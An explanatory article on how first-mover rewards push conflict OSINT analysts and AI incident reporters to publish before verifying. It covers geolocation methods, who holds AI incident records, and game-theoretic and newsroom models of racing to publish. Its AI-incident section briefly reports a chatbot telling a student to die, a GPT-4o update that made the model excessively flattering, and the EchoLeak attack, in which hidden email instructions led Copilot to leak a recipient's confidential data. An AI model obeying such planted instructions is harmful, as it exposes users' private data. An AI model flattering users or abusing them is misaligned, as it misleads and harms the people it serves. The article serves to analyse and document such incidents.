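# Rewards for publishing before verification, from conflict OSINT to AI incident reports

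## Conflict OSINT, AI incidents and what it takes to verify a report

Conflict OSINT (open-source intelligence) is the analysis of public material, such as videos, satellite images and social media posts, to find out what happened in an armed conflict. "Open source" has a different meaning here than in software. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a 2020 manual from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) on investigating war crimes online, applies the phrase to information that any member of the public can lawfully observe, buy or request. The manual reserves "open source intelligence" for material that helps officials make decisions, and uses "open source investigation" for work that aims to gather evidence. In everyday use, OSINT covers both.

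Those who do this work include newsroom teams, human rights groups and hobbyists with a social media account. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can't trust our eyes* (2026) dates the field's rise to the Arab Spring of 2011 and the Syrian civil war, when reporting in person became too dangerous. Phone footage was plentiful, but newsrooms had no settled way of deciding which clips to trust. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* (2026), Browne, who later co-founded the *New York Times* visual investigations team, recalls working at the time for Storyful, a Dublin company that checked such clips for news organizations.

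### How investigators check a war video

People usually copy and forward a picture from a war zone so many times that it reaches viewers without its caption, timestamp or metadata (the details a camera writes into the file), as Baydoun notes in *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools* (2026). The checker has to work out the place and time from the picture itself.

A clip from February 24, 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, showed helicopters flying around a column of black smoke. Some posts placed it near Hostomel airfield, about 25 kilometers from Kyiv, but nobody had yet confirmed that Russian forces were near the capital. *How CNN geolocates and verifies social media footage from Ukraine* (Mezzofiore and Polglase, 2022) describes how CNN's team checked the clip. They first ran still frames through a reverse image search to look for older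 copies online, then compared the weather in the clip with the weather reported for the area. Neither check turned up anything suspicious, so they next tried to match the buildings: a yellow factory with a smaller structure on its roof, two white houses in front of it, a large flat gray building to the right and a low blue one. On Google Earth, only one spot near the airport had that arrangement. The team joined frames from the video into a panorama and matched it to the satellite view building by building. Ukrainian authorities later confirmed that they had downed a helicopter at Hostomel, and a CNN correspondent who was nearby went to the airport to look.

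Matching the features of an image to a map or satellite picture like this is called geolocation. It can be much simpler than in the Hostomel case. *Building expertise through UGC verification*, a handbook chapter on "user-generated content", describes a video of a tank driving past a mosque in Tiji, a small Libyan town. Satellite imagery showed only one major road through the town, with a single mosque on it, and the minaret, dome and a nearby wall matched those in the video.

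Shadows help establish the time of day footage was shot, since their length changes as the sun moves. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which documents abuses in several conflicts, points out in its *Methodology* that this only works for footage shot in daylight with a visible shadow.

These methods have limits, and careful investigators state them. OHCHR advises investigators to write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because a video may have passed through private messaging groups before anyone posted it publicly. CIR calls an item "verified" when its analysts have confirmed the place and date with high confidence. They may confirm that an explosion took place in Kabul and still not know how many people died.

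Within those limits, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the checks, because the maps, satellite images and weather records are open to everyone. This mainly takes time, and it doesn't require permission from the person who filmed the video or the army that appears in it.

### Why the time matters

Time is scarce in this field for a reason the economist Herbert Simon gave in 1971, in an essay on how to design organizations for an information-rich world. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), quotes the best-known line: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Reading or watching anything uses up some of the audience's time. When information was scarce, whoever had it was in a strong position almost regardless of how they presented it. Once there is far more of it than anyone can take in, the audience's time becomes scarce, and publishers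 compete for it.

An attention economy is a setting in which views and followers are scarce in this sense and can be turned into money or influence. Teagan (2025), in *The Economics and Game Theory of OSINT Frontline Photography*, applies the idea to online war reporting and treats attention as a form of revenue. YouTube pays channels a share of advertising revenue. Followers can pay for subscriptions through sites such as Patreon or donate to one-off appeals, and large accounts can attract sponsors or state support. Madyar's Birds, a Ukrainian drone unit that publishes edited footage of its strikes, had more than 180,000 subscribers on its main channel by mid-2025 and has drawn donation campaigns. Influence is also a reward, even for accounts that never earn money.

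Teagan also argues that money changes what people post, because donors respond to dramatic footage of prized targets, such as a destroyed American tank. That is plausible, but some of the paper's curves rest on hypothetical data, so the paper is more useful for understanding how attention can bring in money than for estimating how much it brings in or how strongly posters respond.

If the first account to post a clip gets most of the views, it also gets most of the benefit from them. This extra attention is the first-mover reward. An analyst who spends three hours matching rooftops to check where a clip was filmed may lose that reward to someone who posts without checking. Some war accounts that earn money from their posts have to choose every day between verifying a clip and posting it first.

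### What counts as an AI incident

A striking AI incident can also spread as far as a war video. From here on, "AI incident" means an event in which an AI system's failure or misuse caused harm or came close to causing it. Definitions differ mainly over whether near misses count. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. It uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares this definition with the broader one used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection that includes "an alleged harm or near harm event". Laws that require companies to report incidents use even narrower definitions.

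"Alleged" means that an entry in the database records a claim somebody made, usually in a news article, whether or not anyone has checked it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two thirds came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports.

In a failure, the system does something its developer and user did not want. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini chatbot, which in November 2024 told a student to die. In a misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the system helps, for instance by drafting a fraudulent email aimed at a particular victim. Some events are both. Security researchers found a weakness, called EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. If an attacker sent an email containing hidden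 instructions, the assistant could follow them and reveal the recipient's confidential data without the recipient doing anything.

Who can supply proof depends on whether the incident was a failure or a misuse. After a failure, the user often has the conversation and good reason to share it. In a misuse case, the user is the attacker and will not hand over the prompts. The victim sees only the result, and a fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Attribution (establishing who or what caused an incident) is therefore harder in misuse cases, and a claim that "AI did this" can circulate for a long time before anyone can test it.

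### The records behind an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that an investigator would need. The paper covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, but most of the list also applies to chatbots. The list has three parts: activity logs, which are stored records of what a system received, produced and did; documentation of the system and access to it; and information about the tools. The table below condenses the list, matches each record to the parties likely to have it, and adds the victim's own records. The "developer" is the company that built the model, and the "deploying company" is the one that offers it to users in a product. Sometimes they are the same.

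| Record | What it helps to settle | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts and files | Whether someone asked for the output or provoked it | User; deploying company and developer while they keep logs |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) | Whether the behavior came from the product's own instructions | Deploying company; often the developer |
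| Model's outputs | What the system actually produced | User; deploying company and developer while they keep logs |
| Reasoning trace (the working text a model writes before it answers) | How the model handled an instruction, though the trace can misrepresent the real process | Developer; sometimes the deploying company |
| Tool calls and their results | What an agent did outside the conversation | Whoever runs the agent, which may be the user |
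| Model version and settings | Whether anyone can recreate the event | Developer and deploying company |
| Change logs and training records | Whether a recent update caused the problem | Developer |
| Altered files, received emails, server and bank records | That harm occurred, and when | Victim |

An evidence holder is the party that has the records needed to confirm or refute a claim. Almost anyone can gather enough evidence to check where and when a war video was filmed. But the developer or the deploying company usually holds the decisive records of an AI incident, and outsiders cannot get them by working harder.

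Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a weakness in Copilot, after researchers reported it, and public notices described what had happened. From that public information, Ezell and colleagues could determine that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognized it as an attack and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the record of changes to Copilot's defenses.

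Often no single party has all the evidence of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that the signs can be scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of applications built on a model. The party with the logs also doesn't always know that anything has gone wrong. The paper cites an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Service faults differ from AI incidents, so the number is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a company may depend on a user's complaint to know where in its logs to look.

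Even complete access may leave the cause unclear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had every record in the table except its users' own, but could say only that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined badly.

The records can also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a claim surfaces two months after the event, there may be no record left to check it against unless the user kept a copy.

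### Screenshots, shared links and models on a user's own machine

Most public claims about a chatbot start with a screenshot, which is weak evidence. Anyone can use a browser's built-in tools to rewrite the text on a page before capturing it. Even an honest screenshot can mislead if it leaves out an earlier message in which the user told the model to play a villain. Screenshots also rarely show the system prompt or the exact model version. The methods that work on war footage don't help, because text has no skyline or shadows to check. Even for ordinary web pages, OHCHR accepts a screenshot alone only for an investigator's internal work. For use in court, it requires at least the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page.

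Running the same prompt again does not settle whether a reported output is real either. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and the developer may have changed the model since the report, so failing to reproduce an output is poor evidence that it never appeared. Reproducing it is more informative, but this shows only that the model can produce such text, not that it did so on the day in question.

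A shared chat link is better evidence. Several chatbot services let users publish a conversation as a page on the service's own website, so a reader can be fairly confident that the service produced the words and can read the exchange in order. However, the page may omit personal instructions saved elsewhere in the user's account, the user can usually take it down, and it proves nothing about events outside the chat. A user can also give the developer a conversation's identifying number. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI can use this number to find the matching logs. The company can then check the claim, but the public has to trust its account of the result.

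None of this works for a model that runs on the user's own machine. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to send prompts through the developer, so the developer has no logs of the conversation. Any record that exists is on the user's computer. If the user is a criminal, investigators may have to seize that computer or find files left on a victim's network, and until they do, nobody, including the developer, can confirm which model was involved.

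All this makes AI incident reports harder to compare with war footage. When someone posts an unchecked video on an OSINT account, they often could have checked it but chose not to spend the time. Someone who posts an unchecked claim about an AI system may have had no way to check it, or may have asked the company and heard nothing. A legal deadline, an agreement to wait until a flaw has a fix, the end of an internal investigation, or a user's need for help can also determine when a report appears. The question in each case is whether the reward for being first determined the timing. The best evidence available is the dates when the claim appeared, when someone with the records could have checked it, and when corrections followed. These dates seldom establish motive, because a person hurrying to warn others and a person hurrying to gain followers can publish at the same time.

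## A model of two analysts who can publish now or wait

An analyst who has an unchecked clip often has to guess what a rival with the same clip will do. Teagan models this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The model starts with a single person, who puts in effort (E) and gets attention (A) in the form of views, followers and likes. The effort also costs time and carries risk. The person's utility, a number for how well off they are by their own standards, is

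U = α·f(A) − β·T(E) − γ·R(E)

f(A) is the benefit of attention, T(E) is the burden of time and R(E) is the burden of risk. The Greek letters are positive weights for how much this person cares about each. The benefit flattens out as attention grows, so ten thousand extra views matter more to a small account than to a huge one. Later versions of the equation add a term for money earned from attention, and the weights on time and risk can differ between, for example, a soldier filming at the front and someone at home who reposts the footage.

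The risk term covers both errors and reprisals, and Teagan expects it to grow with effort. That fits the soldier, who is in more danger the more they film, but not an analyst at a desk, whose extra checking makes a mistake less likely. Under this first equation, the desk analyst has no reason to verify anything except any extra attention a verified post brings.

Attention also depends on what other people do, because accounts that post similar material divide the audience between them.

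### The four payoffs

To show how this affects the decision to verify, Teagan imagines two analysts with access to the same new material. Each can publish immediately or wait to verify it. There are four possible payoffs, each of which stands for attention minus costs:

- H (high) goes to an analyst who publishes while the other waits.
- M (medium) goes to each analyst if both publish.
- L (low) goes to an analyst who waits while the other publishes.
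- B (baseline) goes to each analyst if both wait.

Teagan ranks the payoffs H > M > L > B but doesn't assign them numbers. The table uses 4, 3, 2 and 1, the simplest numbers that fit the ranking. The first payoff in each cell belongs to the first analyst.

| | Second analyst publishes | Second analyst waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First analyst publishes** | M, M (3, 3) | H, L (4, 2) |
| **First analyst waits** | L, H (2, 4) | B, B (1, 1) |

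An analyst who publishes alone collects the whole first-mover reward. If both publish, they split the audience. An analyst who waits while the other publishes loses some of the story's value, a loss called preemption, but can still attract some attention by checking the rival's post. If both wait, neither gets any immediate attention.

If the first analyst expects the second to publish, publishing brings 3 and waiting brings 2. If the first analyst expects the second to wait, publishing brings 4 and waiting brings 1. Publishing is better in both cases, so it is the dominant choice, and the same is true for the second analyst. Both therefore publish. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither analyst could do better by changing only their own decision.

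This result requires only that M is greater than L and H is greater than B. It doesn't matter whether B is below L. But B's rank matters a great deal for what could stop the race, and it is the least secure part of the ranking. Two analysts who both wait could presumably publish their verified posts a few hours later and share the audience then. Teagan ranks this outcome last by assuming that they have missed the window in which people care. That is believable for a video of helicopters near Kyiv on the first day of an invasion, but less so for evidence of a war crime, which may matter for years.

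### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The game's payoffs don't fit the classic prisoner's dilemma, although Teagan calls it one. In the standard version, a prosecutor separately offers two suspects a deal. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) states the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for confessing alone, R for both staying silent, P for both confessing and S for staying silent alone.

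If publishing corresponds to confessing and waiting to staying silent, a prisoner's dilemma requires H > B > M > L. In Teagan's ranking, B, the payoff when both wait, comes last, so both analysts do better when both publish (3 each) than when both wait (1 each). The game is still not a prisoner's dilemma if the labels are swapped so that waiting corresponds to confessing, because waiting would then have to be the dominant choice, and it isn't.

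The ranking does match a less famous game, which Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues study in *How individuals learn to take turns*. Two drivers each choose between a fast freeway and a slower side road. A driver does best alone on the freeway, second best when both take the freeway, third best alone on the side road, and worst when both take the side road. If publishing is the freeway and waiting is the side road, this ranking is H > M > L > B. Helbing and colleagues found no commonly used name for the game and proposed "route choice game".

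The correct label matters because people often respond to a prisoner's dilemma by trying to get the players to cooperate. The two suspects would both gain from a binding promise to stay silent, but two analysts with Teagan's payoffs would each lose 2 units by agreeing to verify first. Appealing to the analysts' shared interest therefore won't stop them from racing to publish.

The audience bears the loss, but it has no move in the game and no payoff in the table. Teagan describes both analysts verifying as the social optimum, which can only be true if the audience counts. With the illustrative numbers, and if different people's payoffs can be added together, the analysts get a total of 6 from racing and 2 from waiting, so waiting is better overall only if racing harms the audience by more than 4. In a war, where people may act on a false report of an attack, the harm could easily be that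 large.

The paper contains one idea that could justify calling this a prisoner's dilemma. Teagan notes that false posts damage trust in all analysts, including careful ones. Suppose each analyst loses 2.5 units of trust if either or both publish unchecked. Publishing alone is then worth 1.5, both waiting 1 each, both publishing 0.5 each, and waiting while the other publishes −0.5. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and a pact to verify first would benefit both analysts. With these numbers, however, the shared loss has to be between 2 and 3. If it is smaller, the analysts still prefer both publishing to both waiting, and if it is larger, neither would want to publish while the other waits. Teagan doesn't estimate the size of this loss, and a single bad post by one account among thousands may do the others very little harm.

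Analysts who meet the same rival repeatedly can also take turns being first. Helbing and colleagues show that taking turns earns more than having both players choose the freeway every time if H + L is greater than 2M. They tested this in the laboratory with pairs who played repeatedly for payoffs of 300, 0, −100 and −200. Taking turns earned an average of 100 per round, against 0 when both took the freeway. Many pairs eventually learned to alternate, but it could take a long time. In an example that the paper presents as typical, two players began alternating steadily only after about 220 of 300 rounds.

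With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, taking turns gives an average of 3, the same as both publishing, so the analysts have no reason to take turns. If publishing alone were worth 6, the average would rise to 4 and they would have a reason. Taking turns would help the audience only a little, because one analyst would still publish each story unchecked, though the other would have time to check it. A war account also usually has many rivals and no arrangement with most of them.

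### What happens when a false report is costly

So far, an analyst faces no separate penalty for publishing something false. Teagan adds one in an extended version of the game. The publisher's payoff falls by the penalty for a false report multiplied by the probability that the report is false. This expected penalty is *x*. If the penalty is 5 units and there is a 20% chance that the clip is mislabeled, *x* is 1.

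The analysts in this version can also randomize. Each publishes immediately with some probability *p* and waits the rest of the time. Teagan's equation 2 is meant to give the value of *p* at which the game is in equilibrium. With the expected cost written as *x*, it reads

p = (B − L) / ([H − x − L] + [B − M + x])

The equation has two faults. First, *x* appears twice in the denominator with opposite signs, so it cancels out. According to the printed equation, an analyst whose career would end with one mistake therefore publishes as readily as an anonymous account with nothing to lose.

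The second fault is that under Teagan's ranking the result is never a probability. B is smaller than L, so the numerator is negative. The denominator equals the numerator plus the positive amount H − M. If the denominator is positive, *p* is below zero. If the denominator is negative, it is closer to zero than the numerator, so *p* is above 1. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the denominator is zero and the equation has no solution.

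The correction that follows is this reference's own and does not appear in Teagan's paper. It treats the two analysts as identical and, like the printed equation, leaves out reputation. Suppose the rival publishes with probability *p*. An analyst who publishes can expect

p·M + (1 − p)·H − x

and an analyst who waits can expect

p·L + (1 − p)·B

If one of these were larger, the analyst would choose that option every time. They are willing to randomize only if the two are equal. Setting them equal and solving for *p* gives

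p = (H − B − x) / (H − B + L − M)

The denominator is always positive under Teagan's ranking. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the formula becomes *p* = (3 − *x*)/2 for *x* between 1 and 3. If *x* is below 1, publishing is still better whatever the rival does, and if it is above 3, waiting is always better. The last column of the table shows how often the audience sees at least one unchecked post if the two analysts decide independently.

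| Expected cost of a false report (*x*) | Chance that each analyst publishes at once | Chance of at least one unchecked post |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 44% |
| Above 3 | 0% | 0% |

At *x* = 2, for example, an analyst who publishes gets 1 if the rival also publishes and 2 if the rival waits. An analyst who waits gets 2 if the rival publishes and 1 if the rival also waits. Against a rival who publishes half the time, both options average 1.5.

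A small penalty therefore has no effect, because both analysts still publish every story unchecked until *x* reaches 1. Even a penalty that makes each analyst wait half the time leaves the audience with an unchecked post on three stories out of four, because only one analyst has to publish early.

The analyst's own confidence matters as much as the penalty, because *x* is the penalty multiplied by the probability of error. Someone who is 90% sure of a clip will wait only if the penalty for a mistake exceeds 10 units, two and a half times what they get from publishing alone. An overconfident analyst underestimates *x* and publishes too readily, even when the penalty is severe.

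For values of *x* between 1 and 3, the game has two more equilibria, in which one analyst always publishes and the other always waits. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) calls games of this kind, where players do best by choosing opposite actions, anti-coordination games. Two accounts that know each other might settle into these roles, one breaking stories and the other checking them. Strangers have no obvious way to agree on who publishes first, so the formula's symmetric solution is more natural for them.

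### Reputation and delay

A reputation for accuracy gives an analyst a reason to wait even if nobody penalizes mistakes. Teagan scores reputation, ρ, from 0 to 1 and multiplies the benefit of attention by ρ raised to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, an account with a reputation of 0.9 gets 81% of the full benefit, and an account with a reputation of 0.2 gets 4%. A 0.1 drop in reputation reduces the first account's share by 17 percentage points and the second's by 3. In this model, well-regarded analysts have the most to lose from a mistake, and someone who can abandon an account and start another has very little to lose.

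An analyst's reputation rises with accurate posts and falls with errors. The size of the change depends on the average reputation of the other accounts in the analyst's "verification network", the people who check one another's work. The same error lowers reputation four times as much in a network that averages 0.8 as in one that averages 0.2. Whether a post is right or wrong therefore has little effect on the reputation of an analyst surrounded by careless accounts.

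All of this assumes that attention is worth less to an account that people don't trust. That may be true of influence but not necessarily of money, because a platform that pays by the view also pays for views of false posts. When Teagan adds money to the utility function, reputation no longer appears in the equation, so the paper doesn't show which of the two effects is stronger.

Delay pulls in the opposite direction. Teagan makes attention proportional to

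Q × e^(−κt)

where Q is the quality of the post, *t* is the delay before publication and κ (kappa) sets how fast interest fades. A verified post has a higher Q than an unverified one. A well-connected account also gets more attention than an obscure one at any given quality and delay.

Suppose verification takes three hours and doubles the attention that a post would get at the same moment. If interest halves every hour, only an eighth of it remains after three hours, and the verified post gets a quarter of the attention of an immediate unverified post. If interest halves every six hours, about 71% remains, and the verified post gets 41% more attention than the immediate one. Whether verifying first brings more attention depends on how long it takes relative to how quickly interest fades. Teagan gives no estimate of κ. The paper's examples from the war in Ukraine, such as a race to post footage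 of a destroyed Abrams tank, suggest that being first is valuable, but they don't show how fast that value fades.

Under the formula, if a story stays interesting for long enough, two analysts could each get a higher payoff if both wait than if both rush, which would put B above M. As long as publishing alone still had the highest payoff and L stayed lowest, the game would then be the prisoner's dilemma that Teagan describes. A pact to verify first could work for stories that stay interesting for a long time but fail for those that fade quickly.

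The delay formula accounts for a story gradually losing value as it ages, but not for the sudden loss when a rival publishes it first. It also assumes that an analyst who waits will end up with a verified post. This is reasonable for a video that shows a skyline, but an analyst with a chatbot screenshot may wait for weeks and still have a post that is no better verified than on the first day.

### Two proposals for slowing the race

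Teagan suggests several ways to reward accuracy, and two of them are specific enough to test against the payoffs. The first is a "Verify-to-Amplify" button that would let users flag a post as verified, for instance because someone has matched it to satellite images. The platform would then show the post to more people. The second would stop sites such as YouTube and Patreon from paying for combat footage that nobody has verified.

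The button would raise the payoffs for waiting, L and B. Suppose the publisher loses nothing from a false report. If the button adds 2 units to both payoffs, each analyst publishes immediately half the time instead of always. If it adds 3, neither publishes immediately. A unit of reward for verifying has the same effect as a unit of expected loss from publishing something false.

But a boost may not raise B. Teagan assumes that when both analysts wait, the audience has already moved on, so showing a post to twice as many people may achieve nothing. If the boost raises only L, the chance of publishing immediately is 3/(2 + *v*), where *v* is the size of the boost. That chance is 75% with a boost of 2 and 60% with a boost of 3. No boost to L alone can bring it down to zero, because an analyst who expects the rival to wait still prefers to publish. To end the race, the platform would have to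 revive interest in a stale story.

The button could also backfire. If an account's followers can flag its post as verified within minutes, the platform would boost the unchecked post and raise H and M instead. A milder version of this happens if the first account to post can get the boost later, after somebody else has done the checking. The proposal works only if the flag requires evidence and the extra attention goes to whoever supplied it.

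Cutting payment lowers H and M but not the payoffs for waiting, so its effect depends on how much of the reward is money. Suppose again that a false report carries no penalty, and that money makes up the same share of H and M. If that share is less than a third, both analysts still publish immediately, because publishing when the rival publishes is still worth more than the 2 from waiting. If it is half, H falls to 2 and M to 1.5, and each analyst publishes immediately two thirds of the time. Both always wait only if the share is more than three quarters. Cutting payment would not change the behaviour of an account that a government runs for propaganda, or one whose owner enjoys having influence.

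X, formerly Twitter, has tried something close to the second proposal. From July 2023 it shared revenue with subscribers who had at least 500 verified followers and 5 million views in three months. Mercante (2026) points out in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that these subscribers could earn money even by repeating other people's posts, aggregating news or provoking anger. *New rules revealed* (Pavithran) reports that since March 3, 2026, X has been able to suspend an account's payments for 90 days if the account posts an AI-generated video of armed conflict without saying that AI made it. Further violations can end the payments permanently.

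In the model, this rule raises the penalty for only one kind of false report. Posting a real video from an older war with a new caption doesn't break the rule, even though a reverse image search would catch that kind of mislabeling.

X replaced the whole scheme on September 8, 2026. Its head of creators said the old program's incentives had become "misaligned", because some users were earning money from other people's material. The rules of X's *Original Content Rewards Program* exclude posts copied from another creator and clips of someone else's that a user downloads and re-uploads. This should lower H and M for accounts that race to repost other people's footage. It may also protect some of the reward for checking, since Pavithran lists original analysis among qualifying work. But a post can be original without being accurate, for example when someone films an explosion and immediately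 blames the wrong army.

A platform also has to identify false posts before it can penalize them. On X, users can propose corrections through Community Notes, and the site displays those that enough people of differing views rate as helpful. A platform could use these notes to decide which posts lose their payment. Social Media Today cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that fewer than 10% of submitted notes ever appear. This suggests that many false posts would escape the penalty, although it doesn't measure the share that the system catches, since several notes may address the same post and some notes are themselves wrong. If a penalty reached one false post in ten, and half of an account's clips were false, the penalty would have to exceed 20 units, or five times the payoff of publishing alone, before the account had any reason to wait.

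## What research on news and science shows about races to publish

The two-analyst game has fixed payoffs, so an unchecked post brings the same reward however much the audience trusts it. Economists who study newsrooms use models in which the reward depends partly on trust. They disagree about whether competition leads to more errors, and their models contain no data on actual mistakes. The best measurements of a real race to publish come from structural biology, where a public archive shows how well each team did its work.

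### Why an outlet without rivals still makes errors

In 2019 ABC News led its evening broadcast with what it called exclusive footage of air strikes on Syria, but the footage came from a machine-gun event in the United States. Shahanaghi (2022), in *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, cites this case among others and asks why outlets keep making avoidable errors that lead to lawsuits and the loss of trust and senior staff.

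In Shahanaghi's model, each outlet that looks for proof of a true story will eventually find it, for example when a police contact calls back, but nobody knows when, and proof of a false story never arrives. Each outlet can publish once, at any moment. Shahanaghi calls a report "fake" if the outlet has no proof, even if the story later turns out to be true. A fake report of a false story is an error.

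An outlet that publishes receives

k × α − β (if the story is false)

Here k is the audience for a fully trusted report, which is larger for outlets that publish earlier. Credibility, α, is the probability readers assign to the outlet having proof. The outlet incurs the penalty β when a false report is exposed. Readers can't see whether an outlet has proof, but they understand its incentives and can work out how often an outlet in its position would fake.

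Suppose a single outlet has k = 10 and β = 6. If readers trusted it completely, a false report would bring 10 − 6 = 4 and staying silent would bring nothing, so the outlet would fake. Readers expect this and discount its reports until credibility settles at β/k, or 60%. A false report then brings 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0, no better than staying silent. Even without rivals, the outlet has no proof for four in ten of the reports it publishes.

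The outlet loses from this, because a true story now brings 6 instead of 10. If it could bind itself to publish only with proof, readers would trust it fully, and Shahanaghi proves that it would choose never to fake. An ordinary promise doesn't work, because once readers believe it, the outlet gains by breaking it on the next story, and they can't tell. Only a penalty of at least k keeps a lone outlet honest.

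The formula fits established newsrooms better than it fits anonymous war accounts. It implies that a source facing no penalty for errors would have no credibility and no audience, yet some accounts that face little penalty have large followings. Their followers may overestimate how much the accounts check, or may enjoy the footage without caring whether the caption is right.

### What rivals add

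A rival can give an outlet a reason to fake even when the penalty would keep it honest without one. Suppose the reward for publishing first, k, is 10, the other outlet gets nothing, and the penalty for publishing a false story, β, is 12. Readers trust both outlets, and the story is 50% likely to be true. An outlet that publishes immediately can expect 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4. Without a rival, waiting for proof is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the outlet waits. If an equally fast rival is also looking for proof, each has an even chance of finding it first, so waiting is worth only 2.5 and the outlet publishes immediately. With these numbers, both outlets remain honest only if they think the story is less than about 29% likely to be true.

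An outlet that is confident in a story expects a smaller penalty, as in the two-analyst game. Here it also has more reason to fear that a rival will confirm the story first.

Rivals also learn from each other's reports. If a story is 50% likely to be true and the first outlet to report it has a credibility of 60%, the report raises that probability to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Other outlets are now more confident although they have found nothing themselves, and may publish at once, so five outlets may carry the same story based on one piece of evidence or none. Shahanaghi calls this a copycat effect and suggests it explains why errors cluster, as they did after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

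In the model, readers are right to trust slower reports more. When an outlet loses a lot by being second, it will wait only if a later report earns more trust, so credibility rises over time. Outlets also fake less as time passes, because a true story would probably have produced proof by then. If proof of a true story takes an hour on average, a story that starts with a 50% chance of being true has a 27% chance after an hour without proof. An extra competitor makes faking more common at first, but if it publishes nothing, the others may become more cautious later, because one more newsroom has looked for proof and found none.

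### When competition makes outlets more careful

*The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a model that gives readers another way to judge an outlet. Two outlets each receive an early tip that is more likely to be right than wrong. Each can publish immediately or investigate, which takes resources but always reveals the truth. Only some outlets can investigate, and readers don't know which. Readers see who published first, but not how long anyone worked on the story, and they eventually learn who was right.

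If an outlet publishes second and is right, readers can infer that it investigated. Readers can't tell whether an outlet with no competitors got a story right by investigating or by having a good tip. Competition therefore lets an outlet gain more reputation by checking, but it also means the outlet can lose the scoop while it checks.

Pant and Trombetta measure an outlet's reputation as the probability, from 0 to 1, that readers assign to it being capable, starting at 0.5. Suppose a capable outlet's rival is about to publish, and readers don't expect either outlet to investigate. If both publish together, each gets half the scoop and keeps a reputation of 0.5. If the capable outlet investigates, it loses the scoop but its reputation rises to 1. With a scoop worth 0.4, publishing brings 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so investigating is better if it costs less than 0.3. With a scoop worth 1.2, publishing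 brings 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it is better than investigating even if the investigation is free.

Competition generally increases investigation when a scoop is worth less than a certain threshold and reduces it when the scoop is worth more. By this reference's own calculation, the threshold is close to 1 if few outlets would investigate for its own sake. Scoops on stories that readers need urgently are worth more than the threshold, so competition tends to reduce investigation of them. Pant and Trombetta contrast the *New York Times* investigation of sexual abuse in Hollywood in 2017 with coverage of the Boston bombing, when the *New York Post* put two innocent people on its front page under the headline "BAG MEN". The first hours of an invasion resemble the Boston case, while evidence of a war crime is closer to the Hollywood story.

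The benefit of competition disappears if readers can't see who published first, because competition then only adds pressure. This can happen on social media, where many people see only the most widely shared copy of a clip. The benefit also disappears if readers can see exactly how long each outlet spent on a story, because an outlet can then prove its diligence without a rival for comparison.

A source who wants an unverified claim published quickly can exploit these incentives. The source does best by giving a valuable scoop to both outlets and letting them race, but usually does better by giving a minor one to a single outlet, because two might each investigate it to look better than the other. So an exclusive tip doesn't mean the source wants the outlet to take time checking it.

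Shahanaghi finds that competition does harm, and Pant and Trombetta find the same for valuable scoops. Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, therefore overstates the disagreement by describing Shahanaghi's work as the only paper on speed and accuracy with that finding. Shahanaghi's model differs from Pant and Trombetta's mainly in what the audience can learn. In Shahanaghi's model, readers judge a report before they know whether it is true, while in Pant and Trombetta's they can compare the outlets after the truth comes out.

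Pant and Trombetta report that their main result holds even if the truth sometimes stays hidden. But the chance of learning the truth can matter a great deal in Panova's model, which concerns what outlets report rather than when. In that model, an outlet that wants to look competent has information that contradicts what readers strongly expect. If it is 55% sure of the surprising news, it reports honestly only if readers have at least a 91% chance of learning the truth later. Otherwise it tells them what they already believe. Readers of a claim about an AI system often have a much lower chance, because the records that would settle the claim belong to a company.

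### How rushing affects the quality of protein research

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a crystal of the protein, exposing it to X-rays and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether competition lowers the quality of this work. Their main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein.

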